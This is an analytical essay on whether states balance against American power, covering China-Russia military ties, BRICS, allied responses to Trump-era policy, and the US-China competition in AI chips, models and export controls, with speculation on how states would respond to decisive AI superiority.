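Russia was once the main supplier of weapons in its military relationship with China. *How Deep Are China-Russia Military Ties?*, by Hart, Lin and colleagues, reports that China ordered about 270 Russian fighter aircraft between 1990 and 2005, at a cost of $10–11 billion. China's total arms imports between 2011 and 2025 were about half those of the previous 15 years, as its manufacturers learned, partly through theft, to make what it had bought. In 2019 the Russian state arms company Rostec complained of 500 cases of unauthorised copying over 17 years and singled out China.

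Since 2022 China has helped Russia more than Russia has helped China. Chinese firms sell Russia semiconductors, drone parts and other goods with both civilian and military uses. Between 2023 and early 2024 they supplied over 62 per cent of Russia's imports of computer-controlled machine tools, which its arms factories need. Trade between the two countries reached $244 billion in 2024, twice the 2020 figure, and China now buys half of Russia's oil. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China-Russia Fact Sheet* calls China "the decisive external enabler" of Russia's war.

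China's support helps Russia fight an army that the United States has supplied, but China has limited the harm to itself. It gets cheap energy, military technology and growing influence over Moscow in return for its support. Its relations with the European Union have suffered, but it holds back where sanctions might hurt it more. For example, Wishnick reports that it has not agreed to supply steering and propulsion equipment for Russia's ice-class ships.

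Russian help to China bears more directly on a war with the United States. Russia reportedly agreed in 2023 to equip and train a Chinese airborne battalion, which could be useful in an invasion of Taiwan. Documents also describe joint work on countering Starlink, the American satellite internet network that Ukrainian troops use. Much of this evidence comes from leaked or hacked files, so the details are uncertain. The two countries also train each other's soldiers. Reuters reported that 200 Russian soldiers secretly trained in China in drone warfare and mine clearance, and *The Economist* reported that Russia has taught Chinese troops drone and urban warfare since 2024.

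Hart and colleagues count at least 119 joint exercises by China and Russia between 2003 and April 2026. In July 2024 Chinese bombers flew from a Russian base for the first time, on a joint patrol near Alaska, and the two navies held their first joint submarine patrol in 2025. In a 2026 exercise, the navies practised striking enemy ships and defending against drones. Most of these exercises involve the same branch of each country's forces, such as navy with navy. They have not produced anything like NATO's permanent joint commands.

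The most valuable thing Russia gives China may be a peaceful border. Xi often speaks of "back-to-back" coordination, and Wishnick takes this to mean that China does not have to prepare for threats on two fronts. China can then use troops and money in the Pacific that it would otherwise need in the north. This strengthens China against the United States but requires almost no sacrifice from China, so it meets only half of the standard.

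Lyle Goldstein seems right to say in *Assessing the China-Russia Quasi-Alliance* (2026) that China and Russia's relationship has some features of a military partnership but falls short of an American-style alliance. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, which has good reason to worry about Russia, also considers a formal alliance unlikely soon (*China and Russia allies without a treaty*). According to an article reproduced in Defense Priorities' *China is gaining troubling military know-how from Russia* (2026), Russia would probably not fight over Taiwan, just as China has not fought in Ukraine. Russia could still help China by selling it oil and gas overland during a blockade.

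### BRICS

BRICS began with four large developing economies, Brazil, Russia, India and China, which held their first summit in 2009. South Africa joined soon afterwards. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates followed in 2024 and Indonesia in 2025. The group usually counts eleven members, including Saudi Arabia, which was slow to confirm that it had joined.

Enlargement gave BRICS more weight in world trade but also brought in rival states. Iran and the Emirates attacked each other in 2026. India and China also dispute their border, where a fight in 2020 killed 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers. India works with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad, which Beijing regards as directed against China.

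BRICS leaders met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026 and adopted a joint declaration only after negotiations over the differences between Iran and the United Arab Emirates, according to Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026). The text, reprinted in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), commits members to "strengthening multilateralism and multipolarity" and to giving developing countries a larger role in international institutions. Hussain (2026), in *BRICS found consensus in New Delhi but that also showed its limits*, thought its diluted wording reflected how little the members could still agree on. The Lowy Institute's *BRICS grits its teeth through a New Delhi breakthrough* credits the group with keeping rivals talking, but although this is useful, it does not amount to balancing against the United States.

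BRICS could do most to weaken American power through payments. A system outside the dollar would make American sanctions less painful, so governments would expect less punishment for balancing. But the group's 2024 declaration, quoted in Rediff's *BRICS Boost Trade, Financial Settlement in Local Currencies*, describes its payments initiative as "voluntary and non-binding". Trump has threatened 100 per cent tariffs on members that try to replace the dollar, and India has said it has no such plan. The leaders of Russia and Iran went home from New Delhi without an alternative payment system, according to Eyal's *Beyond hugs and goodwill, leaders of Russia and Iran return home* (2026).

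China and Russia have achieved more on their own. The number of Russian participants in China's cross-border payment system rose from 76 in February 2022 to 210 in June 2026, and the two countries settled over 90 per cent of their 2024 trade in roubles or yuan (Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, *China has become the main external pillar of russia's economy*). These channels make a later break with Washington easier for both governments, though Russia built them because it was already under sanctions.

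By our standard, BRICS is not balancing the United States militarily. It has no defence treaty or common command, and India stayed away from a naval exercise held under the BRICS name off South Africa in January 2026. Some of the group's work might count as soft balancing, but India and the United Arab Emirates are friendly to Washington and are unlikely to have joined a coalition to restrain it.

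### Are American allies balancing or buying insurance?

European governments are spending far more on defence than they did before 2022. In March 2025 Germany changed its constitution so that it could borrow more for its armed forces. That June, NATO members agreed to aim for core military spending of 3.5 per cent of GDP by 2035, plus 1.5 per cent on related needs such as roads and cyber security. But Trump had demanded this increase, which suggests that it is not balancing against the United States, since a leading state does not normally ask others to arm against it.

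An ally might raise its military budget to arm against the United States or because it expects to lose American help, so distinguishing between the two requires other evidence.

| | If allies were balancing | If they were insuring against withdrawal | What the larger allies have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| New forces | Suited to fighting American ships and aircraft | Suited to fighting Russia or China | Bought mainly for war with Russia or China, often from American firms |
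| American troops | Ask them to leave | Try to keep them | Continued to host them |
| Satellites, transport and refuelling aircraft | Replace American support | Replace American support | Begun to build substitutes, slowly |
| Trade | Depend less on the United States | Depend less on the United States | Signed new agreements with others while negotiating with Washington |

Only the first two rows distinguish between the explanations, and both support the insurance explanation. The third still matters for the future, because a Europe that could fight Russia without American satellites and aircraft could also refuse American demands more easily, which Layne would call leash-slipping.

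Denmark had more reason than any other European ally to balance, since Trump wanted to take Greenland from it. In autumn 2025 it chose a French-Italian air-defence system over the American Patriot, but weeks later it announced it would buy 16 more American F-35 fighters. Those aircraft depend on American spare parts and software updates, so they would be a poor choice for a government preparing to fight the United States.

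The allies came closest to hard balancing in January 2026, when several European countries sent small numbers of soldiers to Greenland. They described this as preparation for Arctic exercises. A few dozen soldiers could not have stopped an American landing, but having to attack them would have made seizing the island much harder politically. Trump threatened tariffs on eight countries for supporting Denmark, European governments discussed retaliating, and he dropped the threat within days. The episode fits Paul's definition of soft balancing quite well, since governments worked together to restrain a particular American policy. It did not lead to a lasting military commitment against the United States.

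Canada has concentrated on trade. Roughly three-quarters of its exports went to the United States before the tariffs, and Prime Minister Mark Carney set a goal of doubling exports to other countries within ten years. At Davos in January 2026, he called on "middle powers", countries that rank below the strongest states, to cooperate so that those states could not dictate terms to each of them separately. That month Canada cut its tariffs on a limited number of Chinese electric cars in return for better access for its farm exports. *US allies strengthen middle-power ties on fears of longterm isolationism* (Rao, 2026) reports that by September Carney was open to talks on ending the tariff war with Washington but still intended to diversify Canada's trade.

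Selling to more distant markets is usually less profitable for Canadian firms, so Canada is accepting a cost to reduce its dependence on the United States. But it has added no forces for use against the United States, and the two countries still run a joint air-defence command. The fear in Rao's title is of American isolationism, meaning that the United States will withdraw. Canada clearly also fears American pressure. Diversifying helps protect against both withdrawal and pressure, which is one reason middle powers can agree on it without agreeing on how dangerous the United States is.

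### One great power, two or several?

Whether China can balance alone depends partly on how many great powers there are now. Brooks and Wohlforth still count only one, and call the present system "partial unipolarity", as opposed to the "total unipolarity" of the 1990s. They argue that total output is a misleading measure of modern power, because China may have exaggerated its growth and technology matters more than it used to. By their figures, American firms earned 53 per cent of worldwide profits in high-technology industries, and Chinese firms 6 per cent. In 2021 foreigners paid the United States $125 billion for the use of its intellectual property, and China almost $12 billion.

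Lind counts two great powers, the United States and China. On most of her measures, China is stronger relative to the United States than the Soviet Union was at its peak. In *The Multipolar Mirage* (late 2025), she again argued that the world is not multipolar. India and Russia are close to her economic threshold for a great power but far below the military one. Germany and Japan are wealthy enough but seemed unlikely to build the forces.

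German rearmament is some evidence against that last judgement. Germany plans to spend about €153 billion on defence in 2029, or roughly 18 per cent of the current American budget at recent exchange rates. That would be a large increase, but Germany would still be below 23 per cent, the lower quartile for Lind's historical great powers.

Some writers, such as Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper, argue that the world is multipolar, citing India's growth, Russia's return and the influence of middle powers. The governments of China, Russia and Iran also see the world as multipolar. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that this argument confuses influence with resources. For example, the United States failed to pacify Afghanistan, but that failure did not make any other country its equal. They are right that no third state comes close to the United States and China, on the definition of polarity used since the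 start of this debate.

It is harder to decide whether there is one great power or two. Profits and patents are good evidence of who leads in technology, but weaker evidence of who would win a war near Taiwan. Brooks and Wohlforth also reason in a circle when they treat the rarity of balancing as evidence that the system is still unipolar and then explain that rarity by unipolarity. Lind avoids this circularity by comparing China with earlier great powers. Her evidence is more relevant to whether China can sustain a serious military rivalry, and China's equipment spending since then has strengthened it. Brooks and Wohlforth's counts are more useful for judging whether China can fight far from Asia.

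If Lind is right that the system is now bipolar, China's lack of an alliance with Russia is less surprising, because great powers in a bipolar system rely mainly on their own strength. China would then be balancing as a second great power normally does, and Russia's willingness to fight for it would matter much less than it seems to.

### Does delegitimation come first?

In 2011 Randall Schweller and Xiaoyu Pu argued that a military challenge to a single dominant power has to follow a stage of "delegitimation", in which challengers dispute its right to lead and use nonmilitary resistance to make leading harder. A state that balances when there are several great powers can say it is defending the existing order, but balancing against a sole great power means overturning the order it leads, so others may see the challenger as the aggressor. If other states first came to agree with the challengers,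 a counter-coalition would be easier to form.

China and Russia have certainly challenged the legitimacy of American dominance. At their May 2026 summit they issued a declaration on a multipolar world that opposed "hegemonism", and Xi warned of a return to "the law of the jungle". But they had signed a similar declaration in 1997, around the time China began acquiring weapons to use against the American navy. If delegitimation were a separate stage before military balancing, China should have begun acquiring those weapons later. Nearly thirty years of such statements have not produced a coalition against the United States either.

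American policy in 2025 and 2026 may have done more than Chinese speeches to weaken the American claim to lead. Tariffs on allies, the demand for Greenland and the war with Iran allow China to present itself as the defender of the United Nations and open trade. But many governments have lost trust in Washington without wanting to follow Beijing. CEPA's *Beijing and Moscow's Durable Authoritarian Alignment* notes that China and Russia gave muted responses to American military action in Venezuela and Iran, which probably made them look less reliable to countries seeking a new protector.

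### Is this the balance Waltz forecast?

Waltz was right about China, but its record since 2010, like its earlier record, only partly supports his mechanism. Uneven growth explains most of the size of China's forces, and fear of American power explains much of their design.

China's alignment with Russia fits his theory less well. If the concentration of power had been the main cause, the two states should have been closest around 2000, when the American lead was greatest. Lack of money does not explain why the treaty they signed in 2001 had no defence clause. Their cooperation grew most after 2014 and 2022, when Western sanctions left Russia with few other partners. Brooks and Wohlforth can explain the delay, because on their account the narrower American lead made both states more willing to risk American hostility.

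Goldstein thinks American foreign policy was the main driver of the alignment between China and Russia, while Wishnick puts more weight on domestic politics, especially both leaders' fears for their own rule. Putin's decision to invade Ukraine must also have been an important cause, because it made Russia dependent on China. If Waltz's theory is right, the distribution of power itself should explain much of the alignment, but neither account gives it that role.

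American conduct explains the change among allies better than any shift in power. They had been raising their defense budgets since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but they began planning to manage without reliable American help only when Washington gave them reason to. A president who ended the tariffs and dropped the claim to Greenland could slow that planning, though probably not reverse it.

Japan is the hardest case for Waltz's forecast. He expected it to become a great power in its own right once it doubted American protection. In 2022 it decided to raise security spending from about 1 per cent of GDP to 2 per cent, and it has since bought American cruise missiles that can reach the Asian mainland. But it is arming against China as an ally of the United States.

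## How are governments responding to the American lead in AI?

China has tried to narrow the American lead in artificial intelligence (AI) as well as in weapons. Many other governments are spending heavily on AI, though most buy their chips and models from American companies. Such spending is weak evidence of balancing, because a government may want AI only to make its economy grow. A government's decision to accept worse or more expensive technology so that it depends less on the United States is stronger evidence.

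### How large is the lead?

Comparisons from 2026 put the best Chinese models about one to eight months behind the best American ones. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, assessed Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, on two indexes that each combine many tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. The research service Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores on the public ranking LiveBench, according to 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026).

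| Measure | Chinese model | Distance behind the American leader |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| LiveBench | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81.1 points against 83.4, or about 3 per cent |

The 3 per cent gap, down from about 9 per cent in May, makes the two countries look closer than they are. When two models both answer most questions correctly, the better one can score only a little higher. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to short programming problems and tasks a model carries out as an agent. The Epoch index adjusts for the difficulty of each test, and in early results on a set of hard mathematics problems Kimi K3 scored below a seven-month-old American model. It did worse still at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary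 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and never by less than four. Kimi K3 was therefore close for a Chinese model, but it did not end the American lead. Public comparisons may understate the lead, because American companies were, in scaling01's view, holding back their strongest models.

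The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made itself. Chinese companies can partly make up for this by learning from published research and from American models. But computing power also limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once, and learning from a rival's work does not remove that limit.

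Most of this computing power belongs to companies. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. Washington can bar these companies, and the American firms that design the chips, from selling abroad, so private ownership matters less to other governments than it might seem.

### China's effort to build its own

China began to invest in AI well before the United States restricted its access to chips. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and in 2017 it announced the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In 2022 it launched "East Data, West Computing", a programme to build data centres in western provinces with plentiful energy. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the programme aimed to raise national computing capacity to 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations a second) in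 2025. After Washington banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the Chinese government put more money into replacing them. The chip fund's third round raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024.

China's results are much better for models than for chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. AI chips need specialised fast memory, which the United States also stops China from buying. Epoch projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output would be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's (1 ÷ (11 × 9)). If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, its output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

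China has plenty of electricity, generating more than twice as much as the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei chips equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. That is about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, whereas a server full of H100s needs about 1.3 per chip. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more practical to use, but it does not increase their supply. Even with $6.4 billion of investment, Horinger has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American data centre.

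The Chinese government has also been willing to go without better foreign chips. In 2025, according to press reports, regulators told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying some of the Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed, and barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. That December, President Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, a more powerful chip. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting rule could allow up to a million of them. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. A government that wanted only the fastest possible progress in AI would have encouraged its companies to buy as many foreign chips as they could.

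China's chip policy therefore meets Brooks and Wohlforth's test for balancing better than most of what other states have done about AI, but the behaviour of Chinese companies does not. They have rented Nvidia chips abroad and bought smuggled ones because American chips are better. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power.

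It is less clear that Beijing is racing to build the most powerful AI possible. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks, is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese developers the way it guides those in Silicon Valley. China may care more about being safe from American pressure than about overtaking the United States.

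### The rule on remote access

Until late 2026, a Chinese company could legally use advanced Nvidia chips by renting time on them in another country, such as Malaysia. The US Commerce Department's export-control office says a rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

The rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide companies headquartered in China with computing power above a set limit. The limit is 12,000,000 in the units that American regulators use, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 counts for about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the limit. That is less than 1 per cent of the computing power at Horinger. Data centres that already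 serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures if it continued, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China has acted on such threats before. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which chipmaking equipment requires, then suspended them within weeks as part of a trade truce. This looks more like bargaining than balancing, since China offered to drop the controls in return for concessions.

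Chinese developers also learn from American models by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the methods were becoming more sophisticated, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). American companies have improved their defences. This was one reason the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November target for a new flagship model, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They also said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to lengthen from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign computing power.

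Much of China's progress has depended on American chips and models, and the United States can restrict access to both. Chinese companies previously lacked a commercial reason to buy Huawei's chips, but its restrictions also give them one. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 domestic chips. Analysts still debate whether that is technically plausible.

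### Pooled projects in Europe

External balancing in AI would mean several states combining their money, chips and researchers to reduce the American lead. The European Union has come closest. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip were as powerful as three H100s, one gigafactory would have about a quarter of the capacity of the largest American data centre today.

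The sums involved are also small by American standards. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in one year, compared with $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The €20 billion that the EU plans to spend on gigafactories over several years is about 8 per cent of that American figure. OpenEuroLLM, a joint effort by about 20 European organisations to build open language models, started with a budget of €37.4 million.

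Europe has gained useful machines from this cooperation, but no model that rivals the best American or Chinese ones. JUPITER, a supercomputer that Germany and the EU opened in 2025 at a cost of about €500 million, contains about 24,000 Nvidia chips. European officials justify these projects as much by economic growth as by independence, and Europe buys more American chips as it builds more. By Brooks and Wohlforth's standard, this is not balancing. It could become what Layne called leash-slipping if European companies and governments could do without American cloud services and models, though they would still need American chips.

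### Buying and hosting American systems

Several governments have instead tied themselves more closely to the United States. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and Washington announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, almost 30 times that of Horinger. The Emirates get chips they could not otherwise import and a place in an industry that might replace oil. American companies get land, energy and Emirati money, and the Emirates also promised to invest in data centres in the United States.

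This counts as bandwagoning because the Emirates also made a concession. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. This was narrower than the concession on Huawei that the Emirates had refused to make in exchange for F-35 fighters, but it suggests how much they valued the chips. The Gulf remains a risky place to host American systems. Epoch noted in April 2026 that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz could slow the building of data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

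Other agreements are closer to ordinary purchases. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies, which wanted them for factories, cars and Korean-language models. South Korea was already an American ally and did not have to change its alignment to get them.

A government that relies on American AI gives Washington something to withhold in unrelated disputes, as Britain found in 2025. That September, Britain signed a technology agreement with Washington, while American companies announced £31 billion of investment in the country. Three months later, American officials suspended the agreement because they were dissatisfied with British trade policy.

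### Using both countries' technology

Hedging is easier with software than with chips. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The best Chinese models are open-weight, and many are cheap to use. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a government programme, chose a model from the Chinese company Alibaba as the basis for its South-East Asian language model, while Singapore continued to host large American data centres. This hardly counts as hedging under Lim and Cooper's definition, because the choice of a language model is weak evidence of whom Singapore would support in a crisis.

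Governments find it harder to combine American and Chinese chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy Huawei's AI chips nationwide, and the government withdrew the statement within about a day. Malaysia has nevertheless profited from selling computing power to Chinese customers. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Epoch also found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled from Malaysia to China.

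The November rule makes this middle position less profitable. Besides limiting Chinese customers, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Data centres in Asia have already begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. As with the port near Abu Dhabi, the United States tolerated trade with China until it decided China was gaining a military advantage.

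### The United Nations, summits and standards

The United States has opposed some international efforts to govern AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. When it voted the following February to appoint the panel's 40 members, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and presents itself as the country that will share AI with poorer states.

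These efforts do not fit Paul's definition of soft balancing well. The panel can publish findings but cannot restrict what an American company builds. No consistent coalition has formed either. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries including China signed a declaration that the United States and Britain rejected, but a year later in New Delhi, the United States and China endorsed the same text. In May 2026, Trump and Xi told their officials to set up a channel for talks on AI. American and Chinese companies sit on the same committees in the international bodies that write technical standards for AI, and most of the standards are voluntary.

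The European Union's AI Act constrains American developers more than any UN resolution does, because it is binding and applies to any company that sells AI in the EU. The EU would probably have passed much the same law if the leading developers had been Japanese. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made the American lead obvious, and the same obligations apply to Chinese and European companies.

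### Why middle powers find it hard to unite

Carney's call for middle powers to act together faces a particular problem in AI. Gideon Rachman argues in his Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal adds that companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in disputes over issues like tax. He also thinks the middle powers may never catch up if AI becomes able to speed up its own development.

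In the earlier inequality, p × B > C + S, dependence on foreign AI raises S, the expected punishment. It also lowers p, because each member of a coalition knows that Washington or Beijing can offer the others better access to chips and models if they leave. A country that relies on Chinese models will worry about different threats from one that relies on American data centres, so the members may not agree on whom to resist.

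Open-weight models weaken this argument somewhat. Epoch AI finds that they have been about four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. Once a government has downloaded a model, nobody can take that copy back. But the government still needs chips to run it and has no guarantee that the developer will publish the next version.

Some middle powers are also less dependent on the United States than they look. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory used with them. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea stopped supplying the United States, American companies could not keep expanding their data centres for long. Yet all three depend on American protection and sell to American customers, and the Netherlands and Japan have joined Washington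 in restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China. As with military power in the 1990s, a coalition against the United States could succeed only if American allies changed sides.

### Could any of this prevent a decisive lead?

Only China's response has kept a rival within months of the American leaders. A pooled European effort at its present scale could not do that, nor could anything the United Nations has agreed. China might stay close even if it never matches American computing power, because a follower can see which methods worked. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal artificial general intelligence if China builds it first, and Beijing could do the same if the United States gets there first.

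But staying a few months behind is useful only if the leader cannot do much with those months. scaling01 estimates that Chinese models would take about 11 months to match an American model from April 2026, roughly twice the usual measure of the gap. The usual measure is how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now, so it understates the time China needs to catch up when American progress is speeding up. CNAS argues that even a state with artificial general intelligence would have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, which might be slow or prove unworkable. If so, others would have time to replicate the technology, but a country with a tenth of the world's chips could still run far fewer copies of it.

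## Would other states accept or resist a state with decisive AI superiority?

In 2026 the best Chinese AI models trailed the best American ones by only a few months, and neither country could use AI to dictate to all the others. Decisive AI superiority would be a greater advantage than the United States had even in the 1990s, when it could not have imposed its will on Russia or China without risking nuclear war. Each explanation for why no coalition formed against the United States in those years depends on a condition that decisive AI superiority might preserve or destroy. On balance, these explanations suggest that most allies and small states would go along with the leading state, while nuclear-armed rivals would probably resist while they still could.

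### How large would the lead have to be?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage a country might gain from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. With "subnuclear dominance", it could subdue other states by conventional means, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroyed their infrastructure, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could escape nuclear retaliation too. Only a strategic monopoly would amount to decisive superiority, because a state with a working deterrent can still refuse the leader's most important demands.

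Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human abilities rather than far surpass them, might not bring either advantage. CNAS lists several ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China, including faster economic growth, influence over the world's information and new military capabilities. Each depends on AGI doing valuable work more cheaply than the alternatives.

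Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that AGI would make wars easy to win. Armies try to be unpredictable, so even a perfect planner would sometimes lose. The German attack on France in 1940 could have failed if French and British generals had understood it sooner and moved their forces to the Ardennes. AI might find the best gamble of this kind, but it could still fail. Fast, coordinated drones could overwhelm local defences, but in Ukraine both sides use jamming and netting against them, and an army that relies on drones has to keep replacing them.

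*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question in papers for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, points out that a brilliant weapon design is useless without factories, trained soldiers and thousands of decisions by people who want different things.

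These are good reasons to expect a delay between a laboratory breakthrough and superiority over other states, but weaker reasons to think superiority would never come, because AI that could run factories and research programmes would shorten the delay.

### Would resistance still look hopeless?

Brooks and Wohlforth argued that the American lead after 1991 made balancing too expensive and too dependent on unreliable partners. A decisive AI lead would fully meet both conditions, so their theory predicts that other states would accept it once it existed.

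The years before that look different from the period after 1991. Matching the American military budget in 2001 would have taken about ten countries, several of them American allies, but China has stayed within months of the American AI companies largely by itself. In the earlier inequality, p × B > C + S, a country that needs no partners does not have to worry about one of them dropping out.

A rival could also damage the leader's AI projects instead of matching them. American military strength in the 1990s was spread across hundreds of ships and over 1,000 facilities around the world, which no rival could have disabled in secret. Advanced AI depends on a smaller number of data centres, chip factories and specialists. A large lead therefore protected the United States better in the 1990s than it would protect a state approaching decisive AI superiority.

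### Could other states still feel safe?

Paul thought the major powers refrained from balancing against the United States because they did not fear for their survival as sovereign states. A state with decisive AI superiority could end another country's independence whenever it chose. Other governments might still feel safe, but only if they trusted it not to.

Walt's components of threat lead to the same conclusion. The leader's total power and offensive capability would both be extreme. Distance would give less protection, because a cyberattack crosses an ocean as easily as a land border. Levy and Thompson argued that coalitions against leading sea powers were rare partly because a fleet cannot occupy a capital. But a state whose software could shut down another country's electricity and banks might force that country's government to obey without occupying its capital.

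Other states' responses would then depend almost entirely on the leader's perceived intentions, which can change much faster than its power, as American allies learned in 2025 and 2026. Allies would also compare the leader with its rival. Germany fears Russia more than it fears the United States, and Japan fears China more, so both would probably prefer American superiority to the alternatives. If China had the lead, Japan and other American allies in Asia would be more likely to resist for the same reason. They could also ally with the United States, a far stronger partner than any available to opponents of American power in the 1990s.

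### Would nuclear weapons still protect their owners?

Fearon argues that other states would resist. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker has to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store of warheads at nearly the same moment. Suppose the attack needs 1,000 independent steps. If each is 99.9 per cent reliable, all of them will work only about 37 per cent of the time (0.999^1000). At 99.99 per cent, the figure rises to about 90 per cent. AI might improve reliability that much, but nobody could test the whole operation in advance, so the attacker would not know which figure was right.

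The defender could also adapt by using decoys, moving its launchers at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If sensors could find submarines anywhere in the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could use Lake Superior. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a country from smuggling small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities.

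Leopold Aschenbrenner takes the opposite view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, and that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces. Neither argument has much direct evidence behind it, since nobody has built such systems. Fearon's is stronger on whether a government would dare to attack, because one surviving submarine could destroy several of its cities. It is weaker on timing, because new submarines and launchers take years to build, and Lieber and Press showed in 2006 how exposed a neglected arsenal can become.

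If Fearon is right, a state with an AI lead would have only limited power over nuclear-armed states. He compares conflicts before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the dispute may win. An AI lead might still be decisive against the great majority of states, which have no nuclear weapons.

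Rivals with a safe deterrent might still resist the leader. Monteiro expected nuclear-armed states to tolerate a unipole only if it let their economies grow and left their regions alone. If AI becomes the main source of growth, Beijing will be much more likely to see American limits on China's chip supply as an attempt to hold back its economy. A government that thinks its deterrent is about to fail has an even stronger reason to resist. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House papers, warns that such a government might feel it has to strike first.

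### Would siding with the leader still pay?

A leading AI state could offer friendly states more than the United States could in the 1990s. If its systems designed new medicines and ran factories cheaply, access to them might be worth more than any trade agreement. The leading state could also cut off that access. The United Arab Emirates has already made concessions to get American chips.

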